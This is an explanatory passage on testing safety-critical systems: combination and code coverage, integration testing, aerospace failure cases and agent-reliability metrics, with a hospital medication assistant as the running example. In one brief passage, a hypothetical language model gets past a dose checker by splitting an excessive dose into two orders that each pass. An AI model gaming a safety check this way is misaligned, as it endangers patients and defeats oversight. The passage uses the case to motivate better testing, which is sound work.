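| 322211 | Mandarin | children's | create | long | new | yes |

No smaller set could do this, because language and ward alone have 4 × 3 = 12 pairs and each test can include only one of them.

Tests with higher coverage do not always find more faults. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues cite a study of five programs containing 128 planted faults, in which changing one factor at a time found as many faults as two methods of covering pairs and took fewer tests. Many of those faults may have needed only one unusual value to trigger them. Changing one factor at a time also makes a failure easier to explain. A covering array is more useful when the team suspects that conditions interact.

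The twelve tests cover triples much less well. Each test contains 20 triples, so twelve tests could include at most 240 of the 439 (55 per cent). These twelve include 225 (51 per cent), because 15 triples appear twice. One missing triple is a change to an order, late in a long conversation, under the new filter. The only test that combines a change with a long conversation uses the old filter, so the tests would miss a failure that needs all three conditions.

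Covering every triple would take at least 36 tests, because language, ward and order type alone have 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 possible combinations. For n factors with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover all t-way combinations grows in proportion to vᵗ × log n. Including another factor therefore adds few tests, but moving from pairs to triples multiplies the number by roughly v. With ten on-off factors, 13 tests can include all 960 triples. With 20 factors of 10 values each, one method covers all pairs in 180 tests, but Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo estimate that covering all 4-way combinations might take 20,000. NIST's free test generator, ACTS, can apply different levels of coverage to different factors, so the hospital could require all triples of order type, conversation length and filter version while accepting pairs elsewhere.

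### Code coverage

Programmers also use an older measure, the share of a program that runs during testing. Statement coverage is the share of instructions that the tests execute. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes they produce, so full coverage requires every yes-or-no decision to come out both ways. Full branch coverage guarantees full statement coverage. Organisations often set targets of 85 or 90 per cent for one or the other.

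The US Federal Aviation Administration requires a stricter measure, called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for life-critical software, according to Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues. Testers must show that each condition inside a decision can independently change the outcome. Suppose the medication assistant's permission service allows an order if the user is a doctor or a prescribing nurse, and if the dose is within the limit or a consultant has authorised it. Five tests are enough to achieve MC/DC for this rule.

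| Test | Doctor | Prescribing nurse | Dose within limit | Consultant authorised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | yes | allow |
| 2 | no | no | no | yes | refuse |
| 3 | no | yes | no | yes | allow |
| 4 | no | yes | no | no | refuse |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no | allow |

Each test differs from the one before it in a single condition, and the result changes every time. Tests 1 and 2 would satisfy branch coverage for the whole decision, but if a programmer had forgotten the nurses, they would miss the error and Test 3 would catch it. For a single decision like this one, MC/DC tests cover at least (1 + t) ÷ 2ᵗ of the t-way combinations, or three-quarters of the pairs and half of the triples.

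Software can get a full score on any of these measures and still contain faults. A faulty instruction may run without producing a visible error, and no measure of code can count instructions that nobody wrote. If the ventilator's programmer had written a faulty block for low flow at zero altitude, testers aiming for full statement coverage would have had to run it, but if the programmer had forgotten that case, the testers could have reached 100 per cent without trying it. Code coverage and combination coverage therefore work best together.

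### Why code coverage says little about neural networks

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units called neurons, whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted during training. The program that runs the network does much the same arithmetic for every prompt, so one greeting could execute most of the program's instructions. Statement coverage would then be high, but the tester would know almost nothing about how the model handles drug doses. Code coverage is still useful for the ordinary software around the model, such as the record link and the permission service.

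Researchers have tried measuring activity inside the network instead. The simplest form of neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. More elaborate versions include DeepGauge, which measures activity at several levels of detail, and DeepCT, which counts combinations of neuron activity. These measures are appealing because they give testers a target when there is no code to inspect. Testers can then search for inputs that activate neurons earlier tests did not.

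Critics doubt that reaching the target finds more faults. *M³-Test* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about pictures, cites a later evaluation which found that increasing neuron coverage does not necessarily help detect defects. It therefore judges a set of tests by the failures they expose, using requests that the model answers correctly in their original form. The objection is persuasive because an instruction in a program usually has a known purpose, whereas nobody has specified what most neurons should do, so activating one does not check any requirement. An odd input that activates many neurons may also be unlike anything a nurse would type.

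DeepCT may also need too much computation for large networks, according to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025). A network with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs of neurons, not counting their different levels of activity.

Neuron coverage may still have more modest uses. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) investigates whether such measures can show how varied and balanced a set of language tests is, and whether they can guide the automatic generation of better tests. Either use would help testers choose inputs, but would not make a high coverage score evidence that a model is safe.

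### Applying combination coverage to AI models

Testers can measure combinations in a network's inputs without looking inside the network. The 2025 survey describes LV-CIT, a method for testing programs that attach several labels to an image. It covers combinations of those labels. Another method, CIT4DNN, compresses inputs into a few numerical dimensions, divides each dimension into regions, and covers combinations of regions. These methods choose varied tests, but *TestifAI* points out that such approaches do not model how combined changes affect a network's behaviour.

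The guarantee also depends on how testers define the factors. *M³-Test* describes a model that receives a picture and a written question, either of which testers may alter. Suppose there are three ways to alter the picture (such as blurring it), each at three strengths, and likewise for the text. A team that treats each altered picture as one value has nine picture values and nine text values, so it needs 81 tests to cover every pair. A team that treats type and strength as separate factors has four factors with three values each, and can cover every pair of values in nine tests. Both teams can report 100 per cent 2-way coverage, although the second has tried only nine of the 81 pairings of picture and text. A strongly blurred picture with lightly misspelt text is a single pair under the first scheme and a 4-way combination under the second.

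A related method compares the combinations in two sets of data. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker explain that it began as a way to find the cause of a failure. Testers list the combinations in the failing tests and remove any that also appear in passing tests. Suppose test 101200 is the only one of the medication assistant's twelve tests to fail. It contains 15 pairs, nine of which also occur in passing tests, so six possible causes remain. This reasoning works only if the same combination always produces the same result. A language model may give different answers to identical requests, so a pair that appears in a passing test could still be the cause.

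For machine learning, the same subtraction can show whether the data used to train or test a model resemble the conditions where people will use it. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker give the example of a self-driving vehicle whose simulations include snow under cloud and dry roads in sunshine, but never snow in sunshine. The simulations cover each condition individually, so only a list of pairs reveals the gap. They cite Lanus and colleagues, who proposed using such differences to judge whether a model trained on one set of data will succeed on another, with higher accuracy expected when the difference is small.

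Suppose the medication assistant's supplier has data containing 90 of the 119 pairs, the hospital expects to meet 80, and 68 appear in both. The coverage difference for the hospital is the share of the pairs it expects to meet that are absent from the supplier's data, which is (80 − 68) ÷ 80 = 15 per cent. The 22 extra pairs in the supplier's data do not reduce this figure. A general measure of similarity, the shared pairs divided by all pairs found in either set, would be 68 ÷ 102 = 67 per cent, which is lowered by both the 12 missing pairs and the 22 irrelevant ones.

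Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker present these measures as research tools and leave later work to establish their practical value. A combination counts as present even if it appears in only one example in a million, so a small difference does not show that a model has learned the shared combinations. Someone must also label each example with its factor values, which may be easy for language or ward but harder for a property such as whether a nurse's request is ambiguous.

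### What full coverage leaves out

Even full coverage leaves out factors that nobody listed, such as the hour of the day for the medication assistant. Grouping values can also hide a fault inside a condition that the record marks as tested. If the ventilator's testers had divided flow into "below 5 litres" and "5 litres or more", they could have tried 4 litres at 0 metres, recorded the pair as covered and missed the failure below 2.2 litres. Testers should therefore set group boundaries where the system's behaviour might change, and test on both sides of each one. For conversation length, one such boundary is the point where the language model can no longer take in the earliest messages.

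A table of factors also doesn't record the order of events. Kuhn and Reilly warned that covering combinations would not be effective for most software that must be tested with sequences of events. In the medication assistant, a second agent might edit the record before the dose check or between the check and the approval, and both cases would be entered in the table as "yes". NIST's tools can also generate sequence covering arrays, which are sets of tests in which any t events occur in every possible order. For pairs of events, two tests are enough, one with all the events in some order and one with that order reversed. Neither test controls the time between events, so a fault that appears only when two edits arrive within a tenth of a second could still be missed.

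Finally, testers need a way to recognise a wrong answer. NIST's *Our Research Program* calls the expected output for a test its oracle, and notes that researchers are developing ways to detect a significant number of faults without a conventional oracle. For a simple dose, the oracle can be a calculation. For a vague request such as "put her back on what she had before", a pharmacist must decide in advance which orders would be acceptable and whether the assistant should ask a question instead. If the test program checks only that each order is in the correct format, all twelve tests could pass even if every order is for the wrong drug.

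## Testing subsystems together

The medication assistant could order the wrong dose even if every part passed its own tests and a pharmacist confirmed each answer in those tests. Suppliers test each part against a specification that contains assumptions about the rest of the system. Testers can check those assumptions only by running the parts together.

### Why parts that pass can fail together

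Two parts may depend on different assumptions about the same thing. Suppose the record link supplies the latest weight on file, while the dose checker's designers assumed that nurses weigh every patient on admission. Both parts meet their specifications, but if a child's weight was last recorded two years ago, the checker will calculate dose limits for a much smaller child.

Parts that look independent may also share a resource. If the record database slows down during a nightly backup, the safeguards that rely on it (the record link, dose checker and approval screen) may all stall at once. Engineers often add a spare to protect against breakdowns, but if two identical computers run the same software, an input that makes one fail will make the other fail in the same way.

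Feedback occurs when a part's output affects its own later input. Suppose the dose checker returns its reason for rejecting a draft to the language model, and the model writes another. After a few attempts, the model may split one excessive dose into two orders that each pass. Testers who give the checker one draft at a time will never see this.

Timing can cause failures too. The permission service might grant permissions that last five minutes, while a busy pharmacist takes ten to approve an order. The permission would expire first, so the record link would not write the order, even though the screen shows it as approved.

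People who handle one warning well may struggle with several at once. If the record link fails, the pharmacist might see a missing weight, missing allergies, an expired permission and a dose warning, and have to work out that all four have the same cause while other orders pile up.

### Ways of testing parts together

An interface test joins two parts and checks what passes between them, including messages that are late, repeated or wrong. It needs few resources and can start early, and a failure can be traced to one of two parts. Ten tests for each of the nine interfaces in the assistant's matrix would make 90 tests, but none would reveal the expired permission, because that failure involves the permission service, the approval screen and the record link.

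In staged integration, engineers join two parts, test them, add a third, and continue until the system is complete. If a failure first appears when they add the dose checker, they know to look at the checker and its connections. They have to repeat earlier tests at each stage and write stand-ins for missing parts. A stand-in behaves as its author expects the real part to, so it can hide a mistaken expectation. If the stand-in for the permission service always responds immediately, engineers won't see how the system handles a slow response until they add the real service.

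Hardware-in-the-loop simulation connects a real piece of equipment, running its own software, to a computer that simulates everything around it. In a closed-loop test, the simulation responds to the equipment. If a guidance computer commands a turn, the simulated rocket turns and the computer receives new motion signals. An open-loop test plays a fixed set of signals whatever the equipment does, so it cannot reveal feedback. Engineers must build a simulator whose signals are fast and accurate enough, and they will miss any fault that depends on something the simulator gets wrong. The hospital could run a software version of this test, with the real assistant treating simulated patients whose blood results change after each dose.

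In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a failure and watch how the rest of the system responds. They might disconnect a cable, delay a message or corrupt a reading. Normal runs rarely trigger safeguards, so this is the most direct way to test them. It requires a setup in which the failure can't hurt anyone, and it covers only the failures that testers think to inject. It can also mislead if testers inject the effect of a failure without its cause. For example, if a broken record link would show a pharmacist a wrong dose among three other warnings, testers who show only the wrong dose won't learn how the pharmacist would respond to the real failure.

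An end-to-end run takes the system through a whole task or mission with as many real parts as possible. It can expose assumptions that nobody wrote down. But it is the most expensive of these tests and comes latest. It covers only a few situations, and a failure may be hard to trace. Engineers therefore need the cheaper tests as well. Several of the THAAD missile's test flights failed because of problems that skipped ground tests could have revealed.

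### Test as you fly

Aerospace engineers have a rule called "test as you fly", which means that before launch they should run the actual vehicle, or the closest thing to it, through the actual sequence of events, under flight conditions, with the people who will operate it and the procedures they will use. After the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996, the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) made a similar recommendation. It calls for a test facility with as much real equipment as technically feasible, realistic input data, and complete closed-loop simulations before any mission.

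No laboratory can reproduce a whole rocket flight, so nobody can follow the rule completely. Engineers therefore list each difference between test and flight, along with the reason for it, the fault it could hide, and any other evidence that covers it. A list for the medication assistant might begin like this.

| Difference from real use | Reason | Fault it could hide | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
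| Copied patient records | safety and privacy | slow responses at busy times | load test on the live database |
| Stand-in for the permission service | real service not ready | no answer, or a late one | supplier's tests of the real service |
| Pharmacists know it is a test | they must give consent | approval without reading | none |
| Every run starts at noon | convenience | orders that run past midnight | none |

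The last row takes almost no work to fix once somebody has written it down. The second row needs more care. An entry in the last column is only as reliable as the test it refers to, so somebody must check that the supplier tested late answers.

### The Hubble mirror

The Hubble Space Telescope reached orbit in April 1990, and within two months engineers found they could not focus it properly. Its 2.4-metre main mirror was too flat away from the centre. *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), by a NASA board of investigation, puts the error at ten times the specified tolerance. The telescope should have concentrated 70 per cent of a star's light within a radius of 0.1 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but the actual radius was 0.7 arcseconds. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), the flaw threatened up to half the planned experiments and observations.

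Perkin-Elmer, the contractor, had checked the mirror's shape with an optical instrument called a null corrector. The instrument makes a correctly shaped mirror look like a simple sphere, so any remaining irregularity shows where to polish. The company's instrument contained two small mirrors and a lens, whose spacing had to be right to within 10 micrometres. The lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place, 130 times that limit, so opticians polished the mirror very precisely into the wrong shape. The board thought the operator had most likely bounced light off a cap on the measuring rod, where some non-reflecting coating had broken away, instead of off the end of the rod.

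Two other instruments showed the error. Perkin-Elmer's specialists discounted both because they believed that only their main instrument could measure to 0.01 of a wavelength of light. The board later found that the other two were accurate to 0.02 and 0.14 wavelengths, so either could reveal the mirror's error of about 0.4 wavelengths. Some staff were deeply concerned about the conflicting results, but the board found no sign that they formally raised this outside their division.

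Hubble's fault was in one part, not in how sound parts worked together. The only measurements that Perkin-Elmer trusted came from one faulty instrument. A test of the assembled telescope would have helped mainly because it would not have depended on that instrument.

Engineers ran one end-to-end test of Hubble, to check that the telescope focused in the right place. The test used a beam about 0.3 metres wide, which covers roughly 2 per cent of the mirror's area, and nobody used the test to check the mirror's shape. The board thought careful analysis of the results might have revealed the problem, even though the telescope was lying on its side and gravity distorted the mirror. A full test at the specified accuracy could have required two more mirrors at least as large as Hubble's, and would have cost about as much as the telescope's optical assembly.

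Nobody ran the full test because of that price, but a much coarser and cheaper test would have caught so large an error. The board says that planners thought a test worthwhile only if it matched the accuracy of the individual mirrors. Late in the project, an advisory group recommended simple checks for gross errors. The board attributes the failure to act on this advice mainly to a "total lack of concern" that such an error was possible, and secondarily to cost and schedule problems. The contract's estimated cost had risen several-fold, the programme faced cancellation, and managers saved money by abandoning the final review of the mirror data and reassigning the team.

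### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. It was carrying four scientific satellites worth more than $500 million, Furniss reported for the aviation news service FlightGlobal. The cause was in the guidance units, two identical computers with motion sensors that measured the rocket's direction and movement. One was in use and the other was a spare.

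Their design came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One part of the software aligned the sensors before launch and had no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this let controllers restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 had no use for it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

During those 40 seconds the software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit. The spare unit shut down first, and the active unit shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation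 that had not occurred.

The supplier had rigorously tested the guidance units for environmental conditions, including levels beyond those expected on Ariane 5. But nobody had run a unit through the new rocket's countdown and trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. Engineers ran many closed-loop simulations of the complete flight with much of the real equipment, but with software models in place of the guidance units. They used the real units only in open-loop tests of electrical connections and communications.

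The engineers had originally planned to include them. They considered two methods. One was to mount a unit on a moving table and feed in artificial acceleration signals, which would be accurate but quite expensive. The other was to replace all the motion signals with simulated ones, which would be cheaper and would still run the unit's complete software. They chose the cheaper method, then dropped it in 1992. The board lists four reasons:

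- the units had already qualified as individual pieces of equipment;
- the test electronics could not match the precision of the real sensors;
- engineers could simulate failures of the units only with a model;
- the units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulator in steps of 6, which complicated the connection.

The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the decision wrong. A system test is meant to show that the parts work together in their new use, so keeping the real units would have been better, even with some loss of accuracy. The board also said that engineers may replace a part with a simulator only after checking that earlier tests covered that part completely. Here the system test relied on the equipment test, which had omitted the trajectory. A list of exceptions could have revealed this if its last column had been filled in honestly.

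Either kind of test would probably have prevented the loss. The board concluded that feeding a unit simulated signals for the planned flight would have exposed the fault, and that including the units in the full simulation could have. After the accident, engineers reproduced the failure by running the guidance software on a computer with the actual trajectory.

Confidence in proven equipment seems to have mattered most in the 1992 decision, and none of the four reasons for it was a lack of money or time. Furniss reported that the unit had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches. Those flights were strong evidence about Ariane 4 but an unrepresentative test for Ariane 5. Limited computing capacity contributed to the fault itself. To keep the guidance computer's workload below 80 per cent, programmers had protected only four of seven vulnerable variables against values that were too large.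 They left the horizontal-speed variable unprotected because they believed it had a large safety margin.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS to counteract this. MCAS relied on a sensor that measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the reading was too high while the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

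Boeing tested unintended MCAS activation in a flight simulator by moving the stabiliser as far and as fast as MCAS could, while pilots assessed the danger. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the control column getting heavier. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, Boeing wanted to assess the pilots' response regardless of the cause, so it did not simulate a false sensor reading or the other alerts that such a reading would produce. After Boeing revised MCAS in 2016, pilots reassessed the danger in a simulator, and Boeing kept the rating at "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

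On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after its left sensor read 59 degrees higher than its right, killing 157 people.

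A different crew had faced the same false reading on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. The captain switched off the stabiliser's electric control, switched it back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew also used these switches, but by then the nose was too low for easy control, and the stabiliser later moved again. On all three flights, the pilots' responses differed from what Boeing had assumed.

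Boeing did not run a fault-injection test that fed the simulator a false sensor reading and let it produce every alert that would result. A single run might have been falsely reassuring, because the crew could have coped, as the first Lion Air crew did. Boeing would have needed to test several crews, preferably without telling them what to expect.

The NTSB's findings point to Boeing's mistaken assumptions that pilots would easily recognise an unintended movement and act immediately. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration. However, a joint study by the regulator and the industry had warned in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make mistakes with a particular design. The NTSB's report does not discuss Boeing's budget or schedule, so we cannot tell from it whether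 they played a part. The test would probably have added little cost, since Boeing already had pilots in a simulator.

### Starliner's 2019 flight

Boeing launched its Starliner capsule without a crew in December 2019, on a test flight to the International Space Station. Starliner was supposed to copy the time from its Atlas V rocket during the final part of the countdown, but a coding error made it copy the time too early, which left its clock wrong by 11 hours, according to SpaceNews. After separating from the rocket, the capsule did not fire its engines at the right moment. Interference hampered controllers' attempts to send commands, and the capsule returned to Earth after two days without reaching the station.

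Boeing and United Launch Alliance, which built the rocket, had tested their systems together. Boeing sent electronics loaded with Starliner's flight software to the rocket company's site in Denver, where engineers simulated a launch but stopped when the capsule separated. In Aerospace America's *Complete findings from NASA-Boeing review coming next week*, Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, said that continuing through the first engine burn would have revealed the problem. Boeing tested the rest of the mission in "chunks". A simulation that begins after separation needs a starting clock time, and if testers set the correct time themselves, they remove the fault from the test. NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) notes that Boeing had not run an end-to-end test before the flight.

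The missed burn led engineers to search the software during the flight, and they found a second error. It affected the thrusters on the service module, the section the capsule discards before re-entry, and could have driven that section into the capsule. Engineers corrected it in time. A longer simulation might not have revealed this error unless the simulated thrusters closely matched the real ones. NASA therefore asked for end-to-end tests and for simulators close enough to the flight system to reveal such errors.

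The reason for splitting up the tests is less clear than in the other cases. Mulholland said the team preferred several shorter tests and that the choice was "not a matter at all of the team consciously shortcutting". Crewed flights were already more than two years behind their original date, which makes schedule pressure a plausible reason but doesn't prove it. The joint review by NASA and Boeing made 80 recommendations, 21 of them about testing and simulation, and New Atlas reported that the full list remained secret for commercial reasons. NASA accepted part of the blame. "Our NASA oversight was insufficient," its head of human spaceflight said, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *NASA Says Software Errors May Have Doomed Boeing Starliner Flight Test* (2020).

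The review also called for an end-to-end "run for record" before every flight, using as much flight hardware as possible, according to ClickOrlando's *NASA closes investigation into Boeing Starliner's botched first spaceflight* (2020). Boeing held a full mission rehearsal in April 2021 and planned to repeat it before each flight. These rehearsals tested the software, but gaps remained elsewhere. On Starliner's first flight with astronauts, in 2024, propulsion failures left the capsule temporarily unable to manoeuvre properly as it approached the station. In February 2026 NASA put the flight in its most serious class of mishap and listed "qualification gaps" among the causes.

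### Allowing for hindsight

All four systems had problems that a test could have revealed, but the inquiries began with a failure and worked backwards. Suppose 100 programmes each omit an end-to-end test and three fail as a result. Investigators will write three reports, correctly concluding in each that the test would have exposed the fault. They would write the same reports if only three programmes had omitted the test and all three had failed. Readers therefore can't tell from the reports how dangerous it usually is to omit the test. They would also need to know how many programmes omitted it and succeeded, and how many ran it and failed anyway.

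Omitting a full test may often do no visible harm. Mulholland said that testing a mission in segments was not unique to Boeing, and if he was right, other spacecraft have presumably flown successfully after similar tests. But a successful flight does not prove that a full test would have found nothing. If Starliner's clock had worked, no missed burn would have prompted engineers to search the software, and the thruster error might have stayed there until the capsule came home.

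Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The Hubble board acknowledged that it made its judgements knowing that an error had occurred, and the Ariane board noted that reviewers on a programme of that size deal with thousands of problems and potential failures. The strongest evidence that a team should have known better is therefore what it knew before the failure. Hubble's makers had two conflicting measurements and a recommendation for simple checks, and Ariane's engineers had once planned to include the real guidance units. The NTSB report and the public summaries on Starliner describe no comparable warning about the missing test, so the case against those teams is weaker.

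The four cases offer only limited evidence that tests were skipped for lack of money. Cost clearly ruled out the full-accuracy test of Hubble, and cost and schedule pressure discouraged cheaper checks. In the other three cases, the sources do not show that anyone rejected the missing test because of its price. For Ariane and the 737 MAX, the better-documented cause is a belief that earlier evidence had settled the question. A larger budget might not have helped, because a team that considers a question settled is likely to spend extra money on something else.

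A team can still decide whether a test is worth its cost without knowing how often omissions cause harm. IPS News (2020) reported that Boeing set aside $410 million for a second test flight after the 2019 flight. At an invented price of $1 million, a longer joint simulation would have been worth running if it had more than a 1 in 410 chance of preventing that expense. Hubble's full optical test would have cost about as much as the optics themselves, so it would have needed a far higher chance of finding a fault to be worth running. NASA could reasonably have refused that test and still paid for a rough check for gross errors in the mirror's shape.

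## Checking what a headline result hides

Suppose the hospital has tested the medication assistant's parts separately and together, and has collected thousands of results. The managers who approve the release will probably see only a few figures, such as the share of requests the assistant handled correctly. The supplier plans its tests around that headline measure long before anyone reports it.

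### How one figure shapes a test plan

Suppose the contract requires the assistant to handle at least 98 per cent of test requests correctly. The supplier needs many requests that a program can score, so it writes short ones with a single right answer. It averages the results, so a tenfold overdose lowers the score as much as a misspelt ward name. When money runs short, the supplier keeps the work that produces the score and cuts a study of how carefully pharmacists check orders at the end of a night shift, because the study would take weeks and could not raise the score. All this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

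Headline measures are still useful. A hospital choosing between three suppliers needs a common measure, and the parties to a contract need a threshold they can both check. Fixing the threshold in advance also stops a manager from redefining success after a bad result. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says that this set of programming problems gave a strong signal of progress when it was new, and that developers came to routinely report their scores on it when they released models. Problems arise when people treat such a figure as a summary of everything that matters to the decision.

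### An average of 99 per cent

The medication assistant handles 99 per cent of requests correctly, but its failures are concentrated in long conversations in Arabic. These conversations are a stratum, a subgroup that testers can sample and report separately.

| | Share of requests | Failure rate | Failures per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations in Arabic | 2% | 40% | 80 |
| All other requests | 98% | about 0.2% | 20 |
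| Total | 100% | 1% | 100 |

If the team tests 200 requests in the same proportions as real use, only four will be long conversations in Arabic. The chance that all four succeed is 0.6⁴, or 13 per cent. If the team draws the 200 at random without fixing the number from each stratum, the chance of seeing no failure in this stratum rises to 20 per cent (0.992²⁰⁰), because the sample may include fewer than four such conversations.

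More often, the team will see one or two failures in 200 trials and still report a success rate of about 99 per cent. That figure hides a possible weakness if two failures both came from the only four conversations of one type. Four trials give very wide confidence limits, so the team would need to test more conversations of that type and fewer short English requests.

An average can also improve while the weak stratum gets worse. Suppose an update raises the failure rate for long conversations in Arabic to 44 per cent but halves it for all other requests, to 0.1 per cent. The overall failure rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.98 per cent, so the supplier can truthfully advertise an improvement.

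The obvious remedy is to break the results down by stratum, as some AI leaderboards do. On CAR-bench, GPT-4.1's overall score of 0.37 is the average of 0.57, 0.31 and 0.22 on three groups of tasks. But a breakdown can mislead. The assistant's six factors have 119 pairs of values, and if the team calculates a failure rate for every pair, some will look bad by chance. It is better to choose the most important strata before seeing the results and to treat any surprise elsewhere as a reason for new tests.

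### Average success and reliability

A patient may need eight similar orders during a hospital stay. If the assistant has a 90 per cent chance of handling each order correctly, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it handles all eight correctly is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. In practice the outcomes may not be independent, since one database failure could spoil all eight orders.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure of this kind of reliability for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as changing a booking. In their tests, a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, the agent talks to the customer and changes the company's records, and a program compares the final records with the correct ones. The measure, pass^k, is the chance that the agent succeeds in all k independent attempts at the same task, averaged across tasks.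 If an agent succeeds in c out of n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c,k) ÷ C(n,k)

For example, an agent that succeeds in four of five trials has an estimated pass^2, the chance that two attempts both succeed, of C(4,2) ÷ C(5,2) = 6 ÷ 10, or 60 per cent. Programmers often report pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With a 90 per cent success rate and eight independent attempts, pass@8 is above 99.99 per cent, while pass^8 is 43 per cent. Pass@8 suits a programmer who can try eight solutions and keep one that works, but the patient needs all eight orders to be right.

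Comparing pass^k with average success also helps show whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 43 per cent. Another that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth has the same average but a pass^8 of 90 per cent. The second is easier to manage, because the hospital can find the task it fails and give it to a person. In Yao and colleagues' shop tests, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61 per cent of single attempts and had a pass^8 of about 25 per cent. If all tasks had been equally difficult for it, its pass^8 would have been only 2 per cent (0.61⁸), so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

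*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to 97 banking tasks that require the agent to find rules and procedures among 698 documents. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports in *τ-knowledge* that GPT-5.2, the best model when the benchmark launched in March 2026, succeeded in 25.5 per cent of first attempts and had a pass^4 of 9.3 per cent. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4 and 20.6 per cent. Pass^4 more than doubled, so reliability on these tasks improved proportionally more than average success. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* gives a newer top score of 51.3 per cent, for Qwen3.8 Max, but no pass^k, so it doesn't show whether reliability has kept up.

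In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over about two years. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and made some of the agents' tools fail. Overall reliability rose moderately over that period on the airline tasks from τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks. Most models coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when instructions were reworded. The study used only 26 airline tasks and one software set-up for each benchmark, so another set-up might give different results.

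A consistency score also means little without the average success rate. On the 0-to-1 scale that Rabanser and colleagues use, an agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. On the leaderboard in Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, one agent with an average success of 32.1 per cent scores 0.69 for consistent outcomes, while another with 78.5 per cent scores 0.50. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 per cent.

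### The P-8A and its key performance parameters

The P-8A Poseidon is a patrol aircraft that Boeing developed from its 737 airliner to replace the US Navy's P-3C Orion. Its primary roles are finding and attacking submarines and surface ships. The US Department of Defense's *P-8A December 31, 2012 SAR* (2013), an official progress report, described the programme as on track to meet all its key performance parameters, the few requirements that a US weapon programme treats as essential.

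The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, warned that the software the Navy had approved for operational testing in August 2012 did not resolve sensor problems that affected the P-8A's primary anti-submarine mission. After tests between September 2012 and March 2013, the office concluded that the aircraft was not effective for wide-area anti-submarine search or for gathering intelligence, as Australian Aviation reported. Its flight performance, however, met or exceeded requirements, and it offered more range, payload and speed than the P-3C, according to a passage of the test report quoted by Navy Matters (2014), a blog critical of Navy programmes.

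The aircraft could therefore carry its crew and sensors further and faster than its predecessor, but could not search a wide area effectively when it arrived. Wide-area search is an important part of hunting submarines, though not all of it, and the programme was on course to meet every key parameter without having shown that the aircraft could do it. *Top Weapons Buyer Disputes P-8 Testing Woes* (2014) reported that Admiral Harry Harris, commander of the Pacific Fleet, said in January 2014 that the aircraft was "exceeding its key performance parameters by a wide margin". He and the test office could both have been right, since he was talking about the parameters and the office was assessing the mission.

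The DoD Inspector General (2013) warned that a decision to buy 13 aircraft, at an estimated $2.6 billion, would rest on incomplete test results and could lead to costly retrofits. It recommended delaying full-rate production until the programme manager had demonstrated, among other things, that the aircraft could perform its primary missions, which meeting the key parameters did not show.

The Navy's defence was reasonable. It planned to field a basic version quickly and improve it in stages. In October 2013 DOT&E approved test plans for two further versions, which the Navy intended to be significantly better against submarines and ships. DOT&E found that a new sensor system, tested between March 2014 and February 2015, gave the P-8A an early wide-area search capability similar to that of a P-3C using the same kind of system. A later software release corrected seven other deficiencies, although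 DOT&E judged the resulting improvements marginal. Buying in stages can work well if the buyers know what the first version cannot do, and in this case they knew from the operational tests.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

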